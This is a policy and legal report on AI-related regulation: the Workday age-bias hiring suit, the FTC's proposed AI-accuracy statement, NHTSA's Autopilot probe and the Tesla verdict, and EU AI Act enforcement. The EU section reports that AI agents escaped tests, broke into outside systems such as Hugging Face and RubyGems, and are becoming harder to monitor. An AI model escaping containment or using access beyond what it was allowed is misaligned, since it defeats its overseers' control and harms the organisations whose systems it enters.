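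Most suits over hiring software are likely to allege disparate impact, since few vendors intend to discriminate. Scott (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee that oversees labour law, accused Lucas of ignoring the law and precedent. The president can tell an agency not to use a legal theory, but he cannot repeal the statute that contains it, and the order does not bind judges. Workers can still bring these claims, but they must pay for the suits themselves or find lawyers willing to wait years for payment. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* noted that New York and New Jersey have moved the other way. California's civil rights regulators adopted binding rules on automated hiring tools that took effect in October 2025.

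### The nationwide group and the rulings of 2026

Three weeks after Trump's April order, Lin allowed Mobley to pursue his age-based disparate impact claim on behalf of others. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) covers people nationwide aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and been denied a recommendation. In a collective action, unlike a class action, each person must choose to join.

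Workday objected that the group might include hundreds of millions of people. It had told the court that about 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its system in the period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. Lin answered that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". She thought the central question, whether the software disadvantages older applicants, would have the same answer for everyone, however much weight each employer gave its results.

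The certification was preliminary and only let the plaintiffs notify possible members. Lin said Workday could ask her to break up the group once both sides had gathered evidence. Settling who should get a notice took until December 2025. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

Workday next argued that the federal age discrimination statute lets employees, but not job applicants, sue over disparate impact. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta had read the statute the same way. A 2017 decision from Lin's court had let applicants sue, but Workday contended that *Loper Bright*, which ended deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, had undermined that decision. The charitable arm of AARP, which represents older Americans, filed a brief supporting the applicants.

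Lin ruled for the applicants on 6 March 2026. As HR Dive (2026) reported, she found that the 2017 decision had not depended on deference. She was also persuaded by the EEOC's longstanding position that the statute protects applicants. That position thus helped the plaintiffs more than a year after the agency deleted its AI guidance. The guidance, which lasted only 20 months, would probably have carried much less weight, because judges look for consistency, among other things.

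Workday asked for permission to appeal before the case ended. Lin refused in July because an early appeal would not end the case sooner, according to Mealey's *Interlocutory Appeal Denied In AI Hiring Age Bias Collective Lawsuit* (2026). The appeals court for California may therefore not consider the question for years, and employers with applicants in several regions face rules that differ by region until the Supreme Court decides it.

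California law may give the plaintiffs a stronger basis for their claims. In 2023 the California Supreme Court held that an employer's agent can be directly liable under the state's discrimination statute, and Lin must follow that interpretation. On 22 June 2026 she let the state claims go ahead because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) warn vendors in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that this can expose them to California law even when the applicants live and apply elsewhere.

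The plaintiffs have had less success with their evidence. In January 2026 Lin said their lawyers appeared to have been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its bias-testing data, because attorney-client privilege protected it. Those tests might have largely answered the main question in the case. The ruling gives other vendors a reason to have lawyers direct their testing.

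On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out Workday's arguments. Workday says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the 15,000 people, since each employer chooses whether to switch those features on. The plaintiffs describe the same rejections or silence from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not. Their expert gave no opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data Workday produced does not record it.

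The comparison between employers is weaker than it looks, because people who join a suit over rejections will mostly have been rejected by every employer. It also cannot show whether younger applicants did better where the software was turned on. The lack of an age analysis is a bigger problem, because without one the plaintiffs may be unable to prove the disparity on which their claim depends. The group, which took 10 months to form and notify, could then dissolve.

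Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027, more than four years after Mobley sued. No court has yet decided whether Workday's software discriminates.

### The FTC's proposed statement on AI accuracy

As the EEOC withdrew from the subject, the FTC, now under the president's control, began putting pressure on state laws against biased software. A December 2025 executive order told the FTC to explain when state laws requiring changes to truthful AI output conflict with the federal ban on deception. In early July 2026 the FTC published a proposed policy statement on "the suppression of accuracy in artificial intelligence systems". Companies that "alter or steer" their models' output to comply with laws like Colorado's risk deceiving consumers and facing federal enforcement, according to Law360's *FTC Says Distorting AI Outputs To Follow State Laws Won't Fly*.

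One argument for the statement is that an employer who pays for a ranking of the best-qualified applicants does not get what it expected if the vendor has quietly adjusted the ranking to even out the results between groups. Title VII partly supports this concern, because it has barred employers from adjusting test scores by race or sex since 1991. The FTC also worries that many different state laws will burden companies that sell one product nationwide.

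But a vendor can avoid deceiving anyone by telling its customers what it has changed, so the argument applies only to undisclosed changes. The argument also depends on the unadjusted output being accurate. If a program was trained on the decisions of a company that seldom hired people over 40, its low scores for older applicants may reflect that history rather than their ability, and correcting them could make the ranking more accurate.

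The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, shares the FTC's worry about state laws but opposes the proposal to let the agency search AI output for "undisclosed ideological objectives". In *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), Spence Purnell and Adam Thierer call such searches "algorithmic speech-policing". They argue that rules in large states such as California can become national standards because companies cannot build fifty versions of a model. They want the FTC to act only against state laws that obstruct interstate commerce, and Congress to set a national framework.

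The Electronic Frontier Foundation wants the FTC to withdraw the proposal altogether. Noble and Tsukayama (2026), in *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal*, argue that the government may not make itself the "arbiter of truth". Both groups have a point that applies beyond this administration. An agency that can punish a chatbot's answers as ideologically distorted has to decide which answers are neutral, and a future president could appoint commissioners with the opposite view.

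No final version of the FTC statement was known as of early December 2026. Even a final statement would be guidance, which a later FTC could withdraw as easily as the EEOC deleted its documents. The statement could not by itself override a state law. If the FTC sued a company for obeying such a law, a judge would have to decide whether the federal ban on deception overrides it. The threat of a lawsuit may still influence companies that don't want to be the test case.

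Colorado had already repealed the proposal's main target, its AI Act, by the time the FTC singled it out, according to *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026). The act, which the governor signed in May 2024, required companies that make or use high-risk AI systems, including hiring tools, to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination". In March 2026 HR Dive still expected it to take effect at the end of June, but the state apparently repealed it before it had ever applied to anyone. The EEOC's disability guidance lasted longer than the act, although the agency could delete it in a day.

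The proposed statement could still matter in Illinois, where a law in force since January 2026 prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate and from using ZIP codes as a stand-in for race or other protected traits. The FTC's reasoning is also hard to limit to state law. If Mobley wins, Workday may have to change how its software ranks older applicants to comply with a federal statute. An employer unaware of that change would be no better informed than one unaware of a change made to comply with Illinois law.

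## Tesla's Autopilot before regulators and a jury

In the Workday case, the EEOC offered a legal theory but did not examine the software. Federal safety engineers spent more than two years investigating Tesla's Autopilot, and a Miami jury later judged the same system.

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which manages the car's speed and its distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. The industry classes this as Level 2 on a driving automation scale from 0 to 5, meaning the car can steer, accelerate and brake, but the driver must watch the road at all times and be ready to take over.

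### What NHTSA can do

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes safety standards for cars but does not approve cars before sale. Manufacturers certify that their own models meet the standards, none of which covered systems like Autopilot. NHTSA therefore deals with driver assistance mainly by looking for defects in cars already on the road. A design that works as the maker intended can still be a defect if it creates an unreasonable risk.

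Since 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver-assistance systems. When its investigators see a pattern, they open a preliminary evaluation, which they can upgrade to an engineering analysis. They can test cars at the agency's research centre and demand a company's internal documents, including drafts. If they find a defect, they press the manufacturer to file a recall, which requires it to notify owners and fix the defect for free. NHTSA can also order a recall, but it may then have to defend the order in court.

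### The Autopilot investigation and the recall

NHTSA first investigated Autopilot after Joshua Brown died in Florida in 2016, when his Model S drove under a tractor-trailer crossing the highway. According to AgriNews (2023), the agency criticised Tesla's marketing but closed the case without seeking a recall. It opened a new investigation in 2021, after Teslas repeatedly hit emergency vehicles parked on highways, and upgraded it in June 2022.

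Investigators reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023. They set aside 489 for reasons such as insufficient data, another driver being at fault or Autopilot being off. NHTSA's *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three types. It also lists 20 later crashes in cars that already had Tesla's fix.

| Type of crash | Before the fix | After the fix, as of April 2024 |
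|---|---|---|
| Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path | 211 | 9 |
| Tesla lost grip, for example on a wet road | 145 | 6 |
| Driver turned off Autosteer, apparently by accident | 111 | 5 |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

Fourteen people died in crashes of the first type. To find out whether the drivers had been paying attention, investigators worked out how long the hazard would have been visible. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that in 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data, an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see the hazard. In 82 per cent of the 135 incidents with data on drivers' reactions, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. Yet the drivers had met Tesla's test of attention, which mainly checked for hands on the wheel.

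NHTSA also compared Autopilot with other manufacturers' Level 2 systems and called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining weak driver monitoring with a permissive system. Autosteer switched off when a driver corrected the steering, which could discourage drivers from getting involved. Other companies used names like "assist", while "Autopilot" suggested that the driver was not in control.

NHTSA's investigation found that many drivers had stopped paying attention and that Tesla had not done enough to prevent it. It did not establish whether Autopilot makes driving more dangerous overall. Tesla does not learn of every crash, because its cars generally report one only when an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only 18 per cent of the crashes that American police record.

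NHTSA began presenting its concerns to Tesla on 16 October 2023. On 12 December the company filed a recall of 2,031,220 cars, accepting that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". Tesla delivered the fix as a software update, which enlarged some warnings and made attention checks stricter just after a driver turned Autopilot on and near traffic signals on ordinary roads. Drivers who ignored warnings often enough would lose Autopilot for a week. The update had reached 2,007,492 cars by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

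### The check on the recall and the current inquiries

NHTSA closed the investigation on 25 April 2024 and opened another the same day to see whether the fix worked. The 20 crashes were one reason, according to NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024). With the camera inside a car covered, the agency's testers had also found no difference in when the warnings began before and after the update. Part of the fix made the car slow down more noticeably when a driver accidentally turned off Autosteer, as a signal to take over, but NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) notes that owners had to switch this option on and could switch it off again while driving.

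Twenty crashes among two million cars do not show that the recall failed. NHTSA asked Tesla how many miles the cars had driven with and without the update, figures it would need to compare crash rates. No decision closing the investigation had come to light by early December 2026, more than two and a half years later.

NHTSA's newer inquiries mostly concern Full Self-Driving, a more capable Tesla system that, despite its name, also needs constant supervision.

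- In October 2024 the agency began examining crashes in poor visibility. It upgraded this inquiry in March 2026 to cover more than 3 million cars, citing nine incidents and one death, according to E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode*. NHTSA (2026) found that the software had failed to notice that its cameras could not see properly, or had warned drivers too late.
- In October 2025 it opened an inquiry into nearly 2.9 million cars after reports that the system had run red lights and made illegal manoeuvres. Accardi, in *3 Million Teslas Under Investigation For Dangerous Driving Using FSD*, counted 58 incidents, including 14 crashes. The agency later received more complaints and demanded further data from Tesla by 19 January 2026.
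- It is also auditing Tesla's crash reports, many of which arrived months late, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025).

NHTSA closed another Tesla investigation in 2026 after software updates to Actually Smart Summon, a feature that lets owners move a parked car remotely. It had found about 100 minor crashes and no injuries, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon feature after software updates*.

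### The crash in Key Largo

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo, Florida, in a 2019 Model S with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, but he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. He dropped his phone and bent down to get it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which struck two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

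Her estate sued Tesla in 2021, and Angulo sued in 2022. They settled separately with McGee. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom threw out two of their claims against Tesla but let the jury decide whether Autopilot's design was defective and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers. She also let the plaintiffs seek punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim.

Her ruling, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), describes the evidence on driver monitoring. Autopilot switched off if a driver ignored enough warnings, an event Tesla calls a strikeout. McGee had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car, including one on the trip that ended in the crash. He often pulled over, shifted into park and back to drive, and turned Autopilot on again. Tesla recorded all this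 but did not significantly restrict his use of the system.

The owner's manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, but Tesla's software let drivers use it on county roads like this one. The car detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe but did not sound an alarm or brake. Tesla argued that McGee had overridden the automatic brakes by pressing the accelerator, which the plaintiffs disputed.

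The plaintiffs also pointed to Tesla's marketing. One commercial, which Tesla had partly staged, said the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons". The chief executive, Elon Musk, had said radar gave the car "superhuman sensors". Two days before the crash, he predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe.

The lack of proof that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk's remarks weakened this evidence. He said Musk had not influenced his purchase and accepted that he was responsible for driving safely. But he also testified that he had expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

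### How the jury reached $243 million

The trial began on 14 July 2025, and in August the jury found Tesla liable, assigning 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*. The victims' losses came to $129 million, of which Tesla owed its share, $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, for a total of about $243 million. Some reports give a total of $329 million, which includes McGee's share of the losses. Tesla had reportedly turned down a $60 million settlement offer, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

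Judge Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, ruling that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. Outside groups filed briefs supporting Tesla in July, and no decision had been reported by early December 2026.

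The punitive damages may be the most vulnerable part of the award. Florida generally limits them to three times the compensatory damages, but the two sides disagree about which compensatory figure to use. Bloom used the full $129 million, so $200 million was well within the limit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce and other business groups argue in their *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) that only Tesla's share of those damages should count. That would lower the limit to $127.71 million and Tesla's total to about $170 million.

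Tesla's supporters also want the court to remove the punitive damages entirely. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses that the jury held the driver mainly responsible. The Chamber relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a 2025 decision by a Florida appeals court about another fatal Autopilot crash. That court rejected punitive damages because Autopilot was state of the art, met industry standards and came with repeated warnings. Federal judges applying Florida law normally must follow such decisions unless they have good reason to think the state's highest court would disagree. The Miami jurors had heard about the Banner crash as evidence that Tesla knew of the danger.

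### What the agency and the jury could see

NHTSA could compare hundreds of crashes and several manufacturers' systems. A single case could not have shown that Tesla was an outlier, or that drivers who met the company's attention test were still crashing. But the agency depended on Tesla for much of its data, and some reports came late. Its legal question was also whether the cars were defective, so it had less reason to study what Musk had told the public.

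The jury learned much more about one driver and about what Tesla knew of him. Judges also limited what it could hear about other crashes. In the court's *Order on Admissibility of Other Accidents* (2025), Bloom admitted three that she found similar enough to McGee's, including the ones that killed Brown and Banner. She later let in 211 crash reports from NHTSA, but only to show that Tesla had notice of a danger, according to midpage's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025). These appear to be the 211 frontal crashes from the agency's investigation, since the number is the same. If so, many happened after McGee's crash and could not have given Tesla notice before then.

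The jury also could not see the reports of the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate cars. After Brown's death, the Board urged manufacturers to confine systems like Autopilot to the conditions they were designed for and to monitor drivers better. Tesla, one of the six companies it wrote to, did not reply. Federal law bars the Board's reports from damages suits so that people preparing to sue have no reason to influence them. As the court's *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Reconsideration* (2025) explains, Bloom applied the bar to reports on other accidents too and also excluded the Board's recommendations.

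### Whether the jury judged the engineering badly

The Chamber argues that jurors judge engineering with hindsight. Florida law requires them to assess a 2019 car by the technology of 2019, but they already know that someone died and which feature might have prevented it. They may also overlook the costs of that feature. The plaintiffs faulted the Model S for lacking a block on using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to monitor the driver, and automatic braking for obstacles outside the lane. The Chamber says none of these was standard in 2019. It adds that Tesla could have reduced its risk of being sued by offering no driver assistance, although such systems may save many lives.

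The argument is strongest on braking. A car that brakes for objects beside the road will sometimes brake unnecessarily, and the vehicle behind may hit it. The plaintiffs' own expert, Alan Moore, had not concluded that the emergency brakes should have activated in this crash. Deciding how much unnecessary braking to accept for each collision prevented requires the kind of data that NHTSA collects and juries rarely see.

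The hindsight argument is weaker on driver monitoring. The Board had recommended better monitoring before Tesla built McGee's car, and since 2017 General Motors had sold a Cadillac that watched the driver with a camera and limited hands-free driving to mapped highways. NHTSA's engineers later reached much the same conclusion as the plaintiffs, that Tesla's monitoring was weak. The week-long suspension in the recall was aimed at drivers like McGee, and another of the plaintiffs' experts, Mary Cummings, thought it would probably have prevented the crash. Tesla added the suspension through a software update, which suggests it could have done so earlier. But Cummings conceded that McGee might have been distracted by his phone even without Autopilot.

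The verdict and the recall are hardest to reconcile on where drivers may use Autopilot. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have blocked it on roads like the one in Key Largo, but the recall did not require that. Tesla contends that NHTSA had rejected the Board's recommendations in 2020. If the verdict stands, manufacturers may have reason to add a restriction that the regulator did not require.

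The reply to the Chamber is that lawsuits bring out facts an agency lacks. McGee's 23 strikeouts, for example, show that Tesla's own system had flagged him repeatedly. NHTSA can demand similar records, but it had already closed its main investigation when it asked Tesla for every car's strikeouts in May 2024. The families also had a reason to pursue one crash for years, while the agency had hundreds to consider.

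Discovery did not go smoothly, however. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2025) reported that a Tesla engineer could not explain at trial how Autopilot data from the crash had been deleted or moved. In October 2025 Bloom sanctioned the company for "willful" and "deliberate" conduct in the case, according to Electrek. A company that controls the evidence can make it hard for a jury or an agency to find out what happened.

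The evidence supports the jury's finding of fault better than it supports the size of the punishment. Assigning Tesla 33 per cent of the fault was a moderate judgment about a crash in which the driver was speeding and looking at the floor. The evidence about the car provides no comparable basis for the $200 million in punitive damages. That sum is nearly twice the $105 million that the Chamber gives as a manufacturer's maximum government fine for a related series of violations, which could involve thousands of vehicles.

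## The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models

NHTSA had no safety standard for systems like Autopilot, so it looked for defects after crashes. The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, apply before anything goes wrong. The European Commission enforces them through its AI Office, which it set up in 2024.

### Which rules bind a company

Under the AI Act, a "provider" is a company that develops a model and puts it on the EU market. Providers must document how they built the model, give information to firms that build products on it, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of open-source models are exempt from some of these duties.

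Providers have heavier duties if a model may pose systemic risk, meaning harm on a large scale. They must notify the Commission, test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 explain who these duties apply to. They count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Commission's document will guide enforcement, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. A company that reads the Act differently can argue that in court, but it risks a fine if the judges disagree.

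The voluntary Code of Practice, which includes chapters on copyright and safety, turns the Act's general duties into detailed commitments. Signatories can rely on it to show compliance at least until formal technical standards exist. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance another way. The Commission can fine a company only for breaking the Act, but it considers the company's commitments under the Code when setting the amount.

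Technical standards would carry more legal weight. CEN and CENELEC, two private bodies made up of national standards organisations, write them at the Commission's request. A company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers. No such standard had replaced the Code by early December 2026. Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the companies pushing for industry-led safety standards that autumn, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*.

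| Layer | Who writes it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | European Parliament and member governments | Binds every provider |
| Implementing regulations | Commission | Bind, but mainly cover procedure |
| Guidelines | Commission | Show how the AI Office reads the Act; do not bind courts |
| Code of Practice | Independent experts, after consultation | Voluntary; helps a signatory show compliance |
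| Technical standards | CEN and CENELEC | Voluntary; a company that follows one is presumed to comply |

The European Commission now also publishes advice on the Code. Its *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) covers a single commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It includes a checklist for assigning four jobs: overseeing the risk, owning it, monitoring it and checking that the controls work. A safety manager in San Francisco might therefore work through a non-binding checklist that interprets a voluntary commitment, which in turn interprets one legally binding article of the Act.

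### Drafting the Code

The AI Office opened the drafting of the code of practice to anyone with a stake in the subject. Nearly 1,000 participants signed up in 2024, including AI developers, other businesses, academics, copyright owners and civil society groups. Thirteen independent experts, among them the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, chaired the working groups and wrote the text. They published drafts in November and December 2024 and March 2025. The final version came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline and about three weeks before the duties for providers began.

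The first draft of the Code had measures, sub-measures and performance indicators, which the drafters wanted to keep proportionate to the risks and to the size of the company (European Commission, 2024). Later versions were simpler. The final Code has no performance indicators, and its safety chapter has 10 commitments, down from 16 in the third draft.

The biggest political dispute was over which risks companies had to assess. The third draft moved risks to fundamental rights and democracy onto an optional list. Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, objecting that assessing these risks was "suddenly entirely voluntary", as Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reported. They pointed out in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025) that Parliament and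 the member governments had explicitly included fundamental rights in the Act's definition of systemic risk.

The final Code is a compromise. Signatories whose models pose systemic risk must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. They must also consider whether the model creates other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each company decides this for its own model. The MEPs had the better reading of the Act. The drafters could reply that companies know how to test whether a model helps someone make a weapon, but there is no agreed test for damage to democracy.

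Campaigners also objected to how the Commission ran the process. In April 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained that model providers could attend separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants had to submit questions online in very large meetings. Virkkunen seemed to regard the companies' involvement as an advantage. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the code is aligned with their needs," she said when it came out, according to ASIS International.

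The companies clearly had better access, but it is harder to tell how much they gained from it. The drafters needed information that only developers had, and a voluntary code would have been useless if no developer signed it. The text did become shorter and less prescriptive, but it still calls for providers of the riskiest models to let outside evaluators test them in many cases, a significant demand on companies that guard their models closely. Meta had the same access as its competitors and refused to sign, saying that the Code went beyond the Act.

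Besides OpenAI and Google, the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic and Mistral AI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Microsoft and IBM also signed. Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the safety chapter. The first list of signatories, in August 2025, included no major Chinese developer.

### The AI Office's powers and staff

Before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office relied on regular technical talks with companies, which the European Commission still calls its "first tool of choice". The Office could examine a model only if the company agreed. In the spring of 2026, EU institutions wanted to examine Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. According to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, OpenAI offered the Commission access to a new model of its own, but Anthropic turned down a meeting with MEPs and the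 EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. By June, Anthropic had offered the agency access to Mythos.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents and information, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also require a provider to restrict a model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm. For a company with an annual turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, 40 times the fine that Italy's Garante imposed on OpenAI.

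The regulation that sets out the detailed procedure for evaluations and fines came into force slightly late, on 10 August. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* reproduces the regulation, which covers how a company must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses outside experts, and the company's right to see the file and answer preliminary findings. A court could annul a fine if the Commission ignored these protections.

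Models from before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, so the Commission can't yet use its full powers on every product.

Published figures for the AI Office's staff differ. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reported that Virkkunen told an MEP in June that the Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of whom had technical backgrounds. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Three days later, the Commission announced 38 more people for the Office, according to McNeil (2026), in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. But at the end of September, The New York Times still put the safety unit at about 40, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

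The figures of 36 and 40 probably describe the same unit, and the 38 new people either joined other parts of the Office or had not arrived by September. A few dozen specialists are therefore responsible for testing the models of every large developer. They can draw on a scientific panel of 60 independent experts and on a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers inside AI companies, which may be a cheaper way to learn about problems than testing.

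Even with a much larger staff, the AI Office would have trouble judging whether a company had done enough. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that compliance still depends partly on criteria the companies choose themselves, such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing. The AI Office can fairly easily check whether a provider followed its own safety framework, but to decide that the framework was too weak, officials would need a standard of their own, which the Act does not supply. Lena proposes a public classification of such choices, so that companies would have to disclose them and outsiders could compare them.

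### The first requests for information

Sources give several dates for the AI Office's first formal requests. The best evidence for the sending date comes from Mätzler, whose firm represents some model providers in the EU and whose *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the letters to 24 August 2026. Two days later, Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, and a spokesman confirmed that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests, according to Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026). Some accounts, such as AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026), use 1 September because the Commission officially announced the letters that day.

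Most recipients had to answer questions about copyright. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the Commission wrote to companies that had not published a training data summary or had ignored its informal questions. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to explain how they protect their models from theft, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor the models after release. Virkkunen said some providers had not received the safety questions because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

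A company must answer a formal request. If it doesn't, the Commission can send another, and then fine it for failing to reply.

In October the Commission sent separate requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about AI agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems that summer. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described these as the first real test of the rules, which may be why some readers date enforcement from October. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that by November the Commission was asking how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. It was also asking about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

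Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations into OpenAI and Anthropic that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By then, the Commission had not fined any company under the Act's rules for models.

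### Whether the Act covers models in testing

An investigation would have to address an exemption in the AI Act. The Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. But according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission says the duties for a model with systemic risk apply "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act is product legislation centred on when a product reaches the market.

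The Commission's reading makes practical sense, because assessing the danger of a model escaping only at release would be too late. But a judge would have to reconcile that reading with the exemption. The Commission has an easier argument against a company that already sells advanced models in the EU, because it can say that the break-ins showed poor risk management across the business. Bloomberg's sources suggested that it might argue this. Stan reported that one of the two OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was the company's flagship, Sol. That may also help the Commission, because a model already on sale is difficult to describe as pure research.

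The same uncertainty affects the duty to report incidents. Herbosch (2026) concluded in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in, but that similar future events may fall outside the duty. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a required report about an earlier incident, in May, when its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a public library of software packages.

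Asked on 11 September about the incidents, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could in extreme cases "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). But Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a provider could respond by saying that it had shut down the model and now used a different one. He thought regulators should spell out the precautions they might require, such as limits on a model's internet access until the provider has fixed the problem.

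Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's negotiations on the Act, says the AI Office has the legal powers it needs but lacks political backing, money and expertise. The Commission can order changes itself, and a company that objects has to go to court. California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI over the same break-in, must persuade a judge before any change becomes compulsory.

### The postponed rules for high-risk systems

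Most of the Act's other duties concern AI systems, the finished products that people use, rather than the models inside them. The strictest apply to systems the Act calls high-risk. Some are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in hiring, school admissions, credit scoring or policing. Others are safety components of products such as medical devices and lifts. Their makers must manage risks, use suitable data, keep records, allow human oversight and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Software that screens job applicants, as Workday's does, would normally count as high-risk.

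These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for product components. Six days before the first date, an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force and postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The amendment, which was separate from the GDPR changes the Commission proposed at the same time, left model providers' duties in place. It also added a ban on AI systems that create sexual images of people without their consent, which has applied since 2 December 2026.

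The main official reason for the delay was that the technical standards were not ready. The Commission requested them in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but the standards bodies missed that date. Many member states had also missed the August 2025 deadline to appoint the national authorities that will enforce most of the high-risk rules. In late July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* still noted that enforcement depended on authorities with adequate resources.

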